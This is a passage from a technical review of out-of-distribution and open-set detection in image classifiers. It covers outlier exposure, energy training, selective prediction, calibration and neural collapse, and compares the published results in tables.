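| Ordinary classifier, better training | 0.901 | 0.827 | 0.928 |
| Ordinary classifier, better training and top logit | 0.936 | 0.830 | 0.946 |
| OpenHybrid (specialized), published result | 0.950 | 0.793 | 0.934 |
| ARPL with generated unknowns, published result | 0.910 | 0.782 | 0.930 |
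| ARPL with generated unknowns, better training | 0.939 | 0.825 | 0.945 |

Most of the ordinary classifier's gain came from better training, and only a small part from the new score. When the specialized method received similar training, it had almost no advantage left. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because Vaze and colleagues changed the training and detection improved. But the changes may have helped detection directly, not only by raising accuracy.

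The same training improved both accuracy and detection, so these results show no loss of ability. But the accuracy figures come from familiar kinds of images, so they do not show whether the better classifiers also handled paintings, bad weather or other covariate shift better, or whether they would have rejected such images unnecessarily.

The relationship was weaker on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Vaze and colleagues took networks trained on its standard 1,000 classes and tested them on two sets of 1,000 other classes, one similar in meaning to the known classes and one less similar. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the less similar ones. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

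The unknown classes' similarity to the known ones mattered far more than their number. Replacing the less similar classes with the similar ones lowered the ordinary classifier's AUROC from 0.787 to 0.728, while raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006. At 0.728, a random unknown image scores above a random known one 27% of the time. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the unknown images would therefore also reject many known ones, withholding some correct answers.

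### Missing features or new ones?

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that a network trained only to tell known classes apart reacts differently to an unknown class mainly because it detects the absence of familiar features, rather than the presence of new ones.

The last layers of an image classifier contain features that respond to patterns in the image. The logit for class k is a weighted sum,

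logit_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j,

where z_j is the strength of feature j's response and w_kj is its weight for that class. An unknown object usually contains fewer of the patterns that the network has learned, so fewer features respond strongly and even the highest logit tends to be low. In a network trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, images of known classes produced about 10 responses above a fixed level on average, and images of unknown classes about 6.

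Dietterich and Guyer checked that these missing responses were due to the object and not its background by blurring the object in each photograph and recording which features changed. Weaker responses from features that normally indicate a known object accounted for nearly all the variation in how unfamiliar the unknown images appeared.

If the hypothesis is right, distance from the training data should be a poor guide to unknown classes, because it counts features that are irrelevant to the predicted class. The paper compared the top logit with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the features' usual spread. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.883 for the top logit and 0.597 for the distance. This measure of distance captured open space risk badly, though the idea of open space risk may still be sensible in principle.

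The hypothesis also predicts several failures:

- **Hidden objects.** A familiar object that is partly covered activates fewer features, so the classifier may reject it. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to chance.
- **Mixed scenes.** If a photograph shows a dog beside an unknown animal, the dog activates enough features for the classifier to accept the image, and the other animal goes unnoticed. Locating each object first and scoring it separately might help.
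- **Close relatives.** An unknown class that shares many features with a known one can receive a confident wrong label. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap", and it fits the poor results on similar ImageNet classes.
- **Unrepresented features.** If the only sign of novelty is a pattern that the network never learned to represent, the features may look normal. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes such failures and proposes adding a separate score for new content.

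Hidden objects matter most for useful extrapolation, because the right label is still one the classifier has learned. But the test doesn't measure how many right answers would be withheld. The blur removed most of each object's detail, which may have left the classifier unable to label many of them.

Dietterich and Guyer also improved detection of unknown classes by training the network on additional classes. They chose 10 known and 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on those plus the 80 remaining classes. The score used only the logits of the 10 known classes for both networks. AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886 with the extra classes. This method gives the extra images their own labels, so the network learns features that distinguish them, whereas some methods train a network to be uncertain about outlier images.

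Scores from ordinary classifiers have continued to work well for spotting unknowns. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* later improved on earlier results by adjusting the top logit of already trained networks for the magnitude of their features, which doesn't risk reducing the networks' ability.

### Do accurate classifiers rank their own errors well?

A classifier must also decide when to abstain on images of known classes, which requires giving its right predictions more confidence than its wrong ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured this ability for 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers using AUROC, which here is the chance that a right prediction receives more confidence than a wrong one.

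They illustrate the difference between accuracy and ranking with two models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on the second model's 0.6 predictions never acts on a wrong prediction.

Which model is more useful depends on the penalty for errors. Over 100 predictions, the accurate model gets 95 right and 5 wrong, while the other can give 40 right answers and abstain on the rest. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses 4, the accurate model scores 75 and the other 40. The accurate model falls behind only when an error loses more than 11 points, so perfect ranking makes up for lower accuracy only when the penalty is very large.

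Among real classifiers, distillation improved ranking more than any other training choice. In distillation, a network (the "student") learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they used a given method. Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and its typical gain exceeded those from training on a larger dataset or on images altered to cause errors. It helped even when the teacher ranked its own errors worse than the student did, and the researchers leave open why.

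Some vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did best overall. One was 99% accurate on the images it answered when it answered 47% of them, and 95% accurate when it answered 80%. Other vision transformers did much worse, and neither the amount of training data nor the way the images were altered explained the difference.

Higher accuracy and larger size did not reliably improve ranking. Ranking improved with size and accuracy in the DLA family of networks but got worse in the XCiT family. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence threshold brought its selective accuracy above 95%. The transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, so a user who required that level of reliability could get answers to almost half the images from the transformer and none from EfficientNet.

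This is consistent with the results of Vaze and colleagues, who measured how well networks separate known classes from unknown ones. A network can detect missing features in an unfamiliar object and still be overconfident when it confuses two familiar ones.

### Why rescaling confidence helps so little

Rabanser and Papernot define the "selective classification gap" as how far a classifier's selective accuracy falls below that of a perfect ordering at a given coverage. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the gap at 70% coverage is 8.6 percentage points.

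They trace the gap to five sources:

- noise in the labels, which leaves some answers unpredictable from the image;
- a model too limited to represent the best available rule;
- a confidence score that ranks some wrong answers above right ones;
- chance variation in a finite set of examples;
- practical problems, chiefly incomplete training and a change in the kind of input.

These sources interact, since a more capable network can make fewer errors and also rank the remaining ones better. In experiments on CIFAR-100 and photographs of cars, larger networks came closer to the bound.

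Calibration often does much less to close the gap. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number T, which a designer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. The model's confidence in its top label becomes

1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j/T)),

where d_j is how far the logit of each other label j falls below the top one. Raising T lowers confidence on every image but never changes the predicted label. With only two labels there is a single d, and the image with the larger d has the higher confidence at every temperature. The ranking cannot change.

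With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two images a model is more confident about. Suppose the logits of the two other labels trail the top one by 1 each on a photograph of a fox, and by 0.1 and 3 on a photograph of a wolf. At T = 1, the model's confidence is 0.576 for the fox and 0.512 for the wolf. At T = 3, it is 0.411 for the fox and 0.428 for the wolf, so a threshold between those two values would accept only the wolf. Rabanser and Papernot, who give this example in their appendix, argue that such reversals are rare because they require finely balanced scores. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged.

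Galil and colleagues found otherwise on ImageNet, where temperature scaling usually improved the ranking, often substantially. Two images swap places in the ranking if their confidence levels cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one. The argument from rarity doesn't settle how often this happens, so it has to be measured. ImageNet's 1,000 labels may also allow more reversals than CIFAR-100's 100. Even on ImageNet, models that needed a temperature above 1 tended to rank their errors worse after scaling.

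Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks gave a more dependable improvement in Rabanser and Papernot's tests. The networks often disagree on difficult images, which lowers the average confidence on those images and moves them down the ranking. This reduces the number of right answers withheld at a given risk, but requires running five networks instead of one.

### When no list of known classes exists

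All these tests depend on a list of known classes, and that list was already becoming unreliable in 2021. In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, one vision transformer departed from the trend. It had an advantage because its earlier training included categories that the test treated as unknown.

The problem is much greater for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images and learn from huge collections of pictures and text. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that nobody can list all the categories in such a collection. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data of most leading models, so they can't verify that a category is absent from it.

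*OODBench* therefore treats a case as unfamiliar if training is unlikely to have covered it well, even if its category is not new. An object counts as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the picture's main subject or appears in an unusual form. A bottle at the edge of a street scene might qualify, although every vision-language model has seen bottles.

To find such cases, Lin and colleagues used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, that score how well a label matches an image. They flagged an object if its correct label scored low or if another label scored higher, and then checked samples by hand. Objects flagged by both models formed the hard set, and those flagged by only one formed the easier set. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about everyday and driving scenes, such as whether an image contains a bottle.

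The test covered ten models of the GPT-4o generation, now well behind the leading ones. Most were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard set than on ordinary cases, and GPT-4o was 26% less accurate. Their main error was missing objects that were present. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10% for Gemini and two versions of InternVL, but did not help them find more of the missed objects.

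Some of this drop occurs because Lin and colleagues selected images that were difficult for two related models. The new definition also changes what a good response would be, because the bottle has a correct label, unlike the unknown classes in the older tests. This makes the problem closer to covariate shift, and a model that abstained on every such object would withhold any right answers it could have given. *OODBench* requires a yes or no each time, so its results measure forced-answer accuracy. They don't show whether the models could have identified their likely mistakes and abstained only on those.

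## Image classifiers trained to be uncertain about outliers

Training an image classifier to be uncertain about outliers, which are images of objects outside the classes it knows, makes it much better at rejecting unknown classes. In several experiments, this training also reduced the classifier's accuracy on noisy images of known objects, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

### Two ways to train on outliers

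Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed the simpler method. Outlier exposure takes a trained classifier and continues its training on two batches of images at once, one of labelled images from known classes and one of unlabelled outliers. For a known image, the loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the right label. For an outlier, the loss is the average over all K labels,

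L = −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k.

This loss is lowest, at ln K, when every label has the same probability. With ten labels, a network that gives one label 0.91 and the others 0.01 each has an outlier loss of 4.15, while a network that gives each label 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training minimizes the known-image loss plus w times the outlier loss, so a larger w pushes the network more strongly towards uniform predictions on outliers. After training, an image is rejected if its highest label probability is low.

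The method works only if uncertainty about the collected outliers spreads to other kinds, which it often does. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier to be uncertain about photographs of natural scenes, and it became better at detecting emojis as outliers. But the training outliers have to be varied and realistic. When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

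The second method uses a score called energy. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(f_k(x)),

where f_k(x) is the logit for label k. Energy is low when at least one logit is high. Training penalizes known images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another, for example −25 for known images and −7 for outliers.

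Subtracting 5 from every logit raises the energy by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged. Energy training could therefore, in principle, mark an image as an outlier without making its predicted label less certain. Outlier exposure can't do this because it marks outliers by making their predicted labels uncertain.

Neither method appeared to reduce accuracy much. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 for images so that the effect on accuracy would be "negligible". In Liu and colleagues' tests, energy training changed the error rate from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. These error rates were measured on images like those in the training data, so they don't measure any loss of accuracy on degraded images.

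### The loss appears on noisy images

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tested whether training a classifier to be uncertain about outliers makes it generalize worse. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used ImageNet-RC, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, as outliers. To test detection, they set the acceptance threshold so that 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images passed, then counted how many images from six other collections, such as house numbers and textures, also passed. To test generalization, they added random (Gaussian) noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and required the network to label all of them.

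| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Energy training | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| Prior network | 95.69% | 85.52% | 4.28% |
| SCONE | 95.96% | 78.80% | 7.02% |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |

Out of every 10,000 unknown images, outlier exposure made the network reject about 3,500 that the original network would have accepted. Out of every 10,000 noisy known images, it also made the network mislabel about 1,500 that the original had labeled correctly. The network had to label every noisy image, so these errors reflect lost ability rather than abstentions.

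Outlier exposure raised the average error rate across 15 kinds of image corruption from 23.6% to 32.4%, and the effect varied by kind. The error rate rose from 42% to 82% on images blurred as if by frosted glass and from 18% to 32% on images with frost, but only from 10% to 11% on images with fog. It fell slightly on low-contrast images.

Li, Lu and colleagues found similar losses on both clean and shifted images, using a smaller network and a different set of outliers, TIN-597. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, outlier exposure with TIN-597 reduced accuracy less, leaving it at 80.5% on noisy images. But the model also failed to flag more unknown images, 11.6% instead of 6.6%.

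### Does a stronger push do more harm?

If the outlier loss causes the damage, giving it more weight should make the damage worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the weight in both methods. (The starting error rate here is lower than in their main experiment, so the figures are comparable only within this table.)

| Weight in outlier exposure | Error on noisy images | False acceptances | Weight in energy training | Error on noisy images | False acceptances |
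|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% | 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% | 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% | 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% | 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% | 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

With outlier exposure, each increase in the weight on the outlier loss raised the error on noisy images, while false acceptances fell. This is good evidence that the outlier loss is the cause, but the two effects grew at different rates. The smallest weight produced about 90% of the improvement in detection and 45% of the added error on noisy images. Making the weight a thousand times larger prevented fewer than 3 more false acceptances per 100 unknown images and caused 5 more errors per 100 noisy ones.

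With energy training, the smallest weight cut false acceptances by 6 points without raising the error rate. The last row shows the standard weights, 0.5 and 0.1. Much of the increase in error in the main experiment therefore came from using a large weight where a smaller one would have achieved most of the reduction in false acceptances. Researchers had no reason to choose a lower weight based on accuracy on clean images.

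### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues call the conflict a "sensitive-robust dilemma" and support it with a theorem about detectors that rely on the top probability:

loss on noisy images ≥ C − √2 × (average of √(L − ln K)) − 2d.

The left side is the average of −ln p_y over noisy images of known classes. On the right, L is the outlier loss on test images of unknown classes, so L − ln K is zero when the network's predictions for them are uniform. C is a constant. The discrepancy d is the largest amount by which two networks' disagreement on noisy images of known classes can exceed their disagreement on images of unknown classes, taken over all pairs of networks of this design. It lies between 0 and 1.

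The proof has three steps:

1. A low outlier loss means that predictions on unknown classes are close to uniform.
2. If d is small, networks must behave similarly on both groups, so predictions on noisy images are also close to uniform.
3. A nearly uniform prediction gives the right label a low probability, which makes the loss on noisy images high.

The result concerns loss, not accuracy, and a network can have high loss but still label every image correctly. For example, it could make nearly uniform predictions, giving the right label a probability of 0.11 and each of the nine others about 0.099. The theorem does not rule out such a network, though its labels would be fragile.

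The bound is also weak unless d is small. With ten labels and no doubt about which is correct, C is at most 0.8, so the right side is negative whenever d exceeds 0.4. The bound is then trivially true, because this kind of loss is never negative.

Whether d is small depends on the networks. Suppose an ideal network of the chosen design labels noisy images confidently and correctly, and makes uniform predictions on unknown classes. Relabelling its outputs, so that "cat" becomes "dog", "dog" becomes "frog" and so on, gives another network of the same design. The two networks disagree on every noisy image and agree on every unknown class, so d is close to 1. The theorem therefore can't exclude the ideal network from any design that can represent it.

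Some unknown objects look very much like known ones, as Zhang and colleagues point out in defense of a small d, and no detector will handle those objects well. But d depends on averages over all the images, so a few lookalikes do not make it small. The theorem shows how uncertainty could spread from outliers to noisy images, but not that it must.

The measurements only partly fit this explanation. After energy training with ImageNet-RC, the average entropy of predictions on noisy images, a measure of their uncertainty, rose from 0.11 to 1.05, where 2.30 would mean a completely uniform prediction. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training lowering the largest logits most, which flattens the prediction, even though lowering all logits equally would have been enough. With TIN-597, however, entropy rose only from 0.11 to 0.14 and accuracy on noisy images still fell from 87.35% to 83.67%,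 so something besides spreading uncertainty must have contributed.

### Raising the alarm without changing the answer

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose decoupled uncertainty learning, which separates the predicted label from the signal that an image is foreign. The network's outputs define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter α_k for each label k, and the predicted probability of label k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α values.

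With three labels, the outputs (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both predict probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the second describes a wider range of possibilities around that prediction. The width of this range is called distributional uncertainty, and a network can increase it without changing the prediction.

The method starts from a trained classifier and minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

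- the usual classification loss on known images;
- a penalty on each outlier whose distributional uncertainty has not risen by a set margin;
- a penalty on any change in the predicted probabilities for outliers, compared with the original network.

An older method, the prior network, has the same kind of output but is trained towards α = 1 for every label on outliers. This widens the distribution. It also makes the prediction uniform, which the new method's third term prevents.

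On CIFAR-10, decoupled uncertainty learning reached 88.01% accuracy on noisy images with 5.89% false acceptances. The gain over the original network's 87.35% is within the variation between runs, which suggests that no accuracy was lost. The average error across the 15 kinds of corruption was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% before. Energy training detected unknown classes slightly better with ImageNet-RC, but with TIN-597, decoupled uncertainty learning had the lowest rate of false acceptances of the methods compared, at 6.87%.

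The most informative experiment added the third term to the older methods. With this term, energy training's accuracy on noisy images recovered from 79.03% to 87.45%, while false acceptances rose only from 3.61% to 6.17%. Outlier exposure's accuracy also recovered, to 87.41%, but its false acceptances rose back from 6.63% to 29.56%. This difference would be expected if the conflict comes from using the prediction itself to flag outliers. Energy training can still flag them by the overall height of the logits, but outlier exposure relies on the prediction alone.

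A network that can still classify noisy images correctly may decline to answer on some of them. Zhang and colleagues found that distributional uncertainty rises with noise, from −21.2 on clean images to −17.0 at moderate noise and −14.6 at the strongest level (higher means more uncertain). A detector that rejects images with high distributional uncertainty will therefore reject noisy images of known classes more often than clean ones, including some that the network would label correctly. The reported accuracy does not count these rejections because the network had to label every image.

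Rejecting images because of covariate shift may sometimes be justified. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shift as ranging from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible. In its experiments, naturally occurring artefacts greatly reduced classification accuracy. In medical imaging, where privacy and other constraints make it hard to collect examples of every artefact, a classifier may do better to reject a scan with an artefact than to guess.

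### SCONE and the search for a balance

The earlier method SCONE treats detection and generalization as goals to balance. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) assumed that a deployed classifier receives a stream of unlabelled images that mixes clean known objects, noisy known objects and unknown classes. Training on this stream saves the work of collecting outliers, but a method that treats the whole stream as outliers also learns to reject the noisy known objects.

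With no outlier training, the network labelled 75.05% of noisy images correctly. When the stream served as the outlier pool and house numbers were the unknown class, that accuracy fell to 37.61% with outlier exposure and 20.74% with energy training. With WOODS, a method designed for unlabelled streams, it fell to 52.76%.

WOODS raises the energy of images from the stream while keeping the energy of at least 95% of clean known images below zero. SCONE modifies WOODS by lowering that limit, for example to −10. Noisy versions of known objects produce outputs close to those of clean ones, so lowering the energy of the clean images also lowers the energy of the noisy ones.

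| Energy limit for known images | Accuracy on noisy images | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| −1 | 55.55% | 2.56% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 3.19% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 19.04% |

Moving the limit to −10 raised accuracy by 32 points, but the model also accepted 9 more unknown images per 100. A stricter limit only made detection worse. SCONE at −10 was more accurate than the network that never trained on the stream, and it was also better at detecting house numbers. The best of six detectors applied to that network accepted 12.89% of them, more than SCONE did. SCONE lost this advantage in detection on other unknown classes. It accepted 37.56% of photographs of places, while the best detector on the network that never trained on the stream accepted 21.95%.

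SCONE had an advantage that most deployed classifiers would lack, because the stream it trained on contained the same kind of noise and the same unknown classes as the test. Zhang and colleagues removed the noisy images from its training to match the other methods' conditions, so their figure of 78.80% is for SCONE trained without them. This is a fair test of SCONE as an ordinary outlier method, but not in the setting Bai and colleagues designed it for.

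Their own results were quite different when the stream contained no noisy images. Both WOODS and SCONE then kept accuracy on noisy images at about 76.5%, slightly above the original network's, and accepted fewer than 2% of house numbers. Detection was easy because the training outliers came from the same source as the test outliers. Still, outlier training did not harm generalization in this case. A narrow pool of house numbers may be easier to separate from noisy animals and vehicles than a broad pool of natural photographs.

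### Larger photographs

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on 200 classes of full-size ImageNet photographs, with the other 800 classes as outliers. This time, accuracy on noisy images fell only slightly, from 74.84% for the original network to 74.75% after outlier exposure and 73.31% after energy training. Across 15 kinds of corruption, outlier exposure lowered the average error rate from 57.9% to 57.1%.

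But the benefit almost disappeared too. The share of unknown images wrongly accepted fell from 58.23% to 53.62% with outlier exposure and rose to 59.73% with energy training. Scoring the original network by energy, without further training, gave 51.94%. Decoupled uncertainty learning did best but still accepted 49.14%, and its accuracy on noisy images was 75.59%.

These results can't show that scale removes the conflict, because no method detected outliers as well as on CIFAR-10, where the damage occurred. The training may have been too weak to improve detection or cause damage by much. The unknown classes were also harder to detect. Decoupled uncertainty learning accepted 31% of texture images but 72% of the images from SSB-hard, a collection chosen to resemble the known classes. A fair test of scale would take an ImageNet classifier that rejects most unknown images after outlier training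 and compare its accuracy under noise with the original's.

Bai and colleagues came closer to that condition by using 100 ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants as the unknowns. WOODS accepted 10.50% of the unknowns and labelled 44.46% of noisy images correctly. SCONE labelled more of the noisy images correctly (65.34%) but also accepted more of the unknowns (27.13%). The conflict can therefore appear with large photographs, at least when noisy known images are mixed into the outlier pool.

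Training a classifier to be more accurate does not reliably improve outlier detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined once advanced training methods raised accuracy above that of the standard recipe. This qualifies the close link between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues found in 2021. The networks were all the same size, so the result does not show how scale affects detection.

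### Detection with fewer outliers, or none

All the outlier methods depend on the images a designer collects. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, show that a network can overfit to its outliers and miss unknown images that differ strongly from them. In a toy example with three known classes, training with outliers from 10 classes gave only partial detection, while training with outliers from 1,000 classes worked better. Since varied outliers are expensive to collect, their method blends pairs of existing ones into new images. The network then learns to reject a wider range of images, but this does not by itself stop it from rejecting known objects in noisy images.

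*Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares three versions of outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 73.94% accuracy on familiar images, and a method that averages network weights gave 69.94%. Correcting the averaged weights raised accuracy to 72.69% and also improved detection. Under the energy score, false acceptances of house numbers fell from 75.00% to 59.89%. The larger loss of accuracy without the correction was therefore avoidable. The comparison did not include accuracy on shifted images, where the largest losses had appeared.

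Leaving the network's weights unchanged is the safest way to preserve accuracy. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests several outlier detectors that adjust a trained network's internal activations. With each of them, average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images stayed close to the unmodified network's. One version improved accuracy on some corruptions, such as altered contrast, and reduced it on others.

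In *ΔEnergy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train vision-language models such as CLIP for both goals without using any outliers. These models classify a photograph by comparing it with short texts like "a photo of a dog". The detection score, also called ΔEnergy, measures how much the energy rises when the similarity to the best-matching text is set to zero.

Suppose an image of a known class has scaled similarities of 6, 2 and 2 to three texts. Resetting the 6 to zero raises the energy by 3.3. If an image of an unknown class has similarities of 3, 2 and 2, resetting the 3 to zero raises the energy by only 0.8. The known image's energy depends much more on its best match, so a large increase suggests that the class is known.

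Fine-tuning then uses a few labelled images of known classes. It freezes the image and text encoders and adjusts only some learned context added to each class name. For every training image, the method keeps the features that contribute most to the best match, hides the rest, and penalizes any resulting rise in energy. This is meant to make the match depend more on the object's own features, so that a change of style or background affects it less.

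Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this raises a lower bound on ΔEnergy for known classes. They also prove that the classification loss has similar curvature with and without the hidden features, a property that other researchers have linked to better generalization. These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The theorem that known images score higher than unknown ones requires that known images already have stronger best matches, in which case raw similarity would also separate the two groups. The result on generalization requires that the features of shifted images stay close to those of the originals.

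The method beat recent alternatives by 10% to 25% in AUROC on difficult tests, and Zhu and colleagues report that it also generalized better. These results are only loosely comparable to those from CIFAR-10 classifiers, because the "unknown" classes were missing only from the fine-tuning data, and CLIP's earlier training may have included many examples of them.

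## Tightly clustered features: better detection, worse transfer

The last layers of an image classifier usually pull images of the same class close together. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that layers with tight clusters were better at detecting images unlike the training data, while layers with looser clusters gave better features for learning new classes. They concluded that one set of features cannot work well for both tasks, and built networks with a separate set for each. These networks mostly outperformed ordinary ones. However, other studies have found that tight clusters can make detection worse.

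### How classes shrink to points

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described neural collapse, the extreme case of tight clustering. It develops when training continues after a network labels almost every training image correctly. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class average, and these averages spread out evenly. The weights of the final layer line up with the averages, so the network comes to assign each image the label whose average is nearest to its features. The researchers observed this in three network designs and seven datasets.

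With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). In the limit, the averages of three classes are 120 degrees apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and those of a hundred classes are about 90.6 degrees apart.

In the three-class case, each photograph of a cat, dog or horse can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. Early in training the dots form three wide clouds, with long-haired cats on one side of the cat cloud and short-haired cats on the other. A fox lands at the edge of the dog cloud, no farther from its centre than many dogs. After collapse, each cloud has shrunk to a corner of the triangle. The fox shares features with both dogs and cats, so it lands between their corners, where there are no familiar images, and is easy to reject. But all the cats now sit on the same spot, so a new classifier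 that uses only the dots' positions can't tell long-haired cats from short-haired ones.

The usual measure of collapse, NC1, compares the spread within classes to the spread between class averages. For features along a single line, it is

NC1 = (variance within classes) / (variance between class averages) / C.

Lower NC1 values mean tighter clusters. If two classes have averages at −1 and +1 and a variance of 0.25 each, NC1 is 0.25/1/2 = 0.125. Halving the width of both classes lowers it to 0.031, and complete collapse gives 0.

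The drawing assumes that new photographs of cats land on the cat corner too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on training images may not carry over to test images. In several settings, more collapse in training coincided with worse performance on test images or new tasks.

### The tunnel effect

Clusters tighten gradually from layer to layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's contribution by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that layer's features alone. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, probes came close to the network's final accuracy by the seventh layer. The remaining layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, mostly compressed the features until they varied in only about as many directions as there were classes.

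The researchers' tunnel effect hypothesis is that sufficiently large networks split into earlier layers, which build useful features, and later layers (the "tunnel"), which compress those features and so hinder generalization to new data. They trained probes to recognize ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never learned. In most cases, the probes' accuracy peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it.

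Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found that this depends heavily on the training data. In 39 of 64 networks, the last hidden layer kept less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy on new classes, but in four it kept at least 95%. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share kept from 64% to 78%. More classes and higher resolution also helped, while more images per class made little difference. The paper's revised hypothesis is that the tunnel shrinks as the training data become more diverse, and can disappear.

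### A separate layer for each job

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan trained networks on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and tested them on eight other datasets, including flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. In VGG17, a standard image network, layers with more tightly clustered features tended to detect unfamiliar images better but transfer worse. Detection error is the share of images from the other datasets that are accepted when the energy-score threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Transfer error is the error rate of a new classifier trained on the network's features with labelled examples from the other dataset. Across VGG17's layers, NC1, which is lower when features are more tightly clustered, correlated at 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error.

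Their method divides the network into an encoder, which keeps its features varied, and a projector after it, which forces them into tight clusters. A penalty on the encoder discourages collapse:

L = −(1/N) Σ_n ln(distance from image n to its nearest neighbour),

where the distance is between features scaled to length 1, and the neighbours come from the same batch of N images. An image whose nearest neighbour is 0.5 away adds 0.69 to the sum, and one whose neighbour is 0.005 away adds 5.30. Because the penalty grows without limit as the distances approach zero, no class can shrink completely to a point. The paper calls this entropy regularization, since entropy measures how spread out the features are.

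The researchers set the weights of the projector's two layers to the evenly spaced pattern of neural collapse before training and never update them. They use the whole network to label known classes or detect foreign images. To learn new classes, they discard the projector and train a new classifier on the encoder's features.

| Network | Features | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
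| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.92% | 49.54% |
| VGG17 | New encoder | 2.175 | 87.62% | 41.85% |
| VGG17 | New projector | 0.393 | 65.10% | 66.36% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 1.110 | 97.40% | 49.42% |
| ResNet18 | New encoder | 1.762 | 86.17% | 47.72% |
| ResNet18 | New projector | 0.341 | 69.70% | 63.08% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.467 | 90.17% | 52.68% |
| ViT-Tiny | New encoder | 5.769 | 90.89% | 52.63% |
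| ViT-Tiny | New projector | 2.748 | 83.16% | 63.53% |

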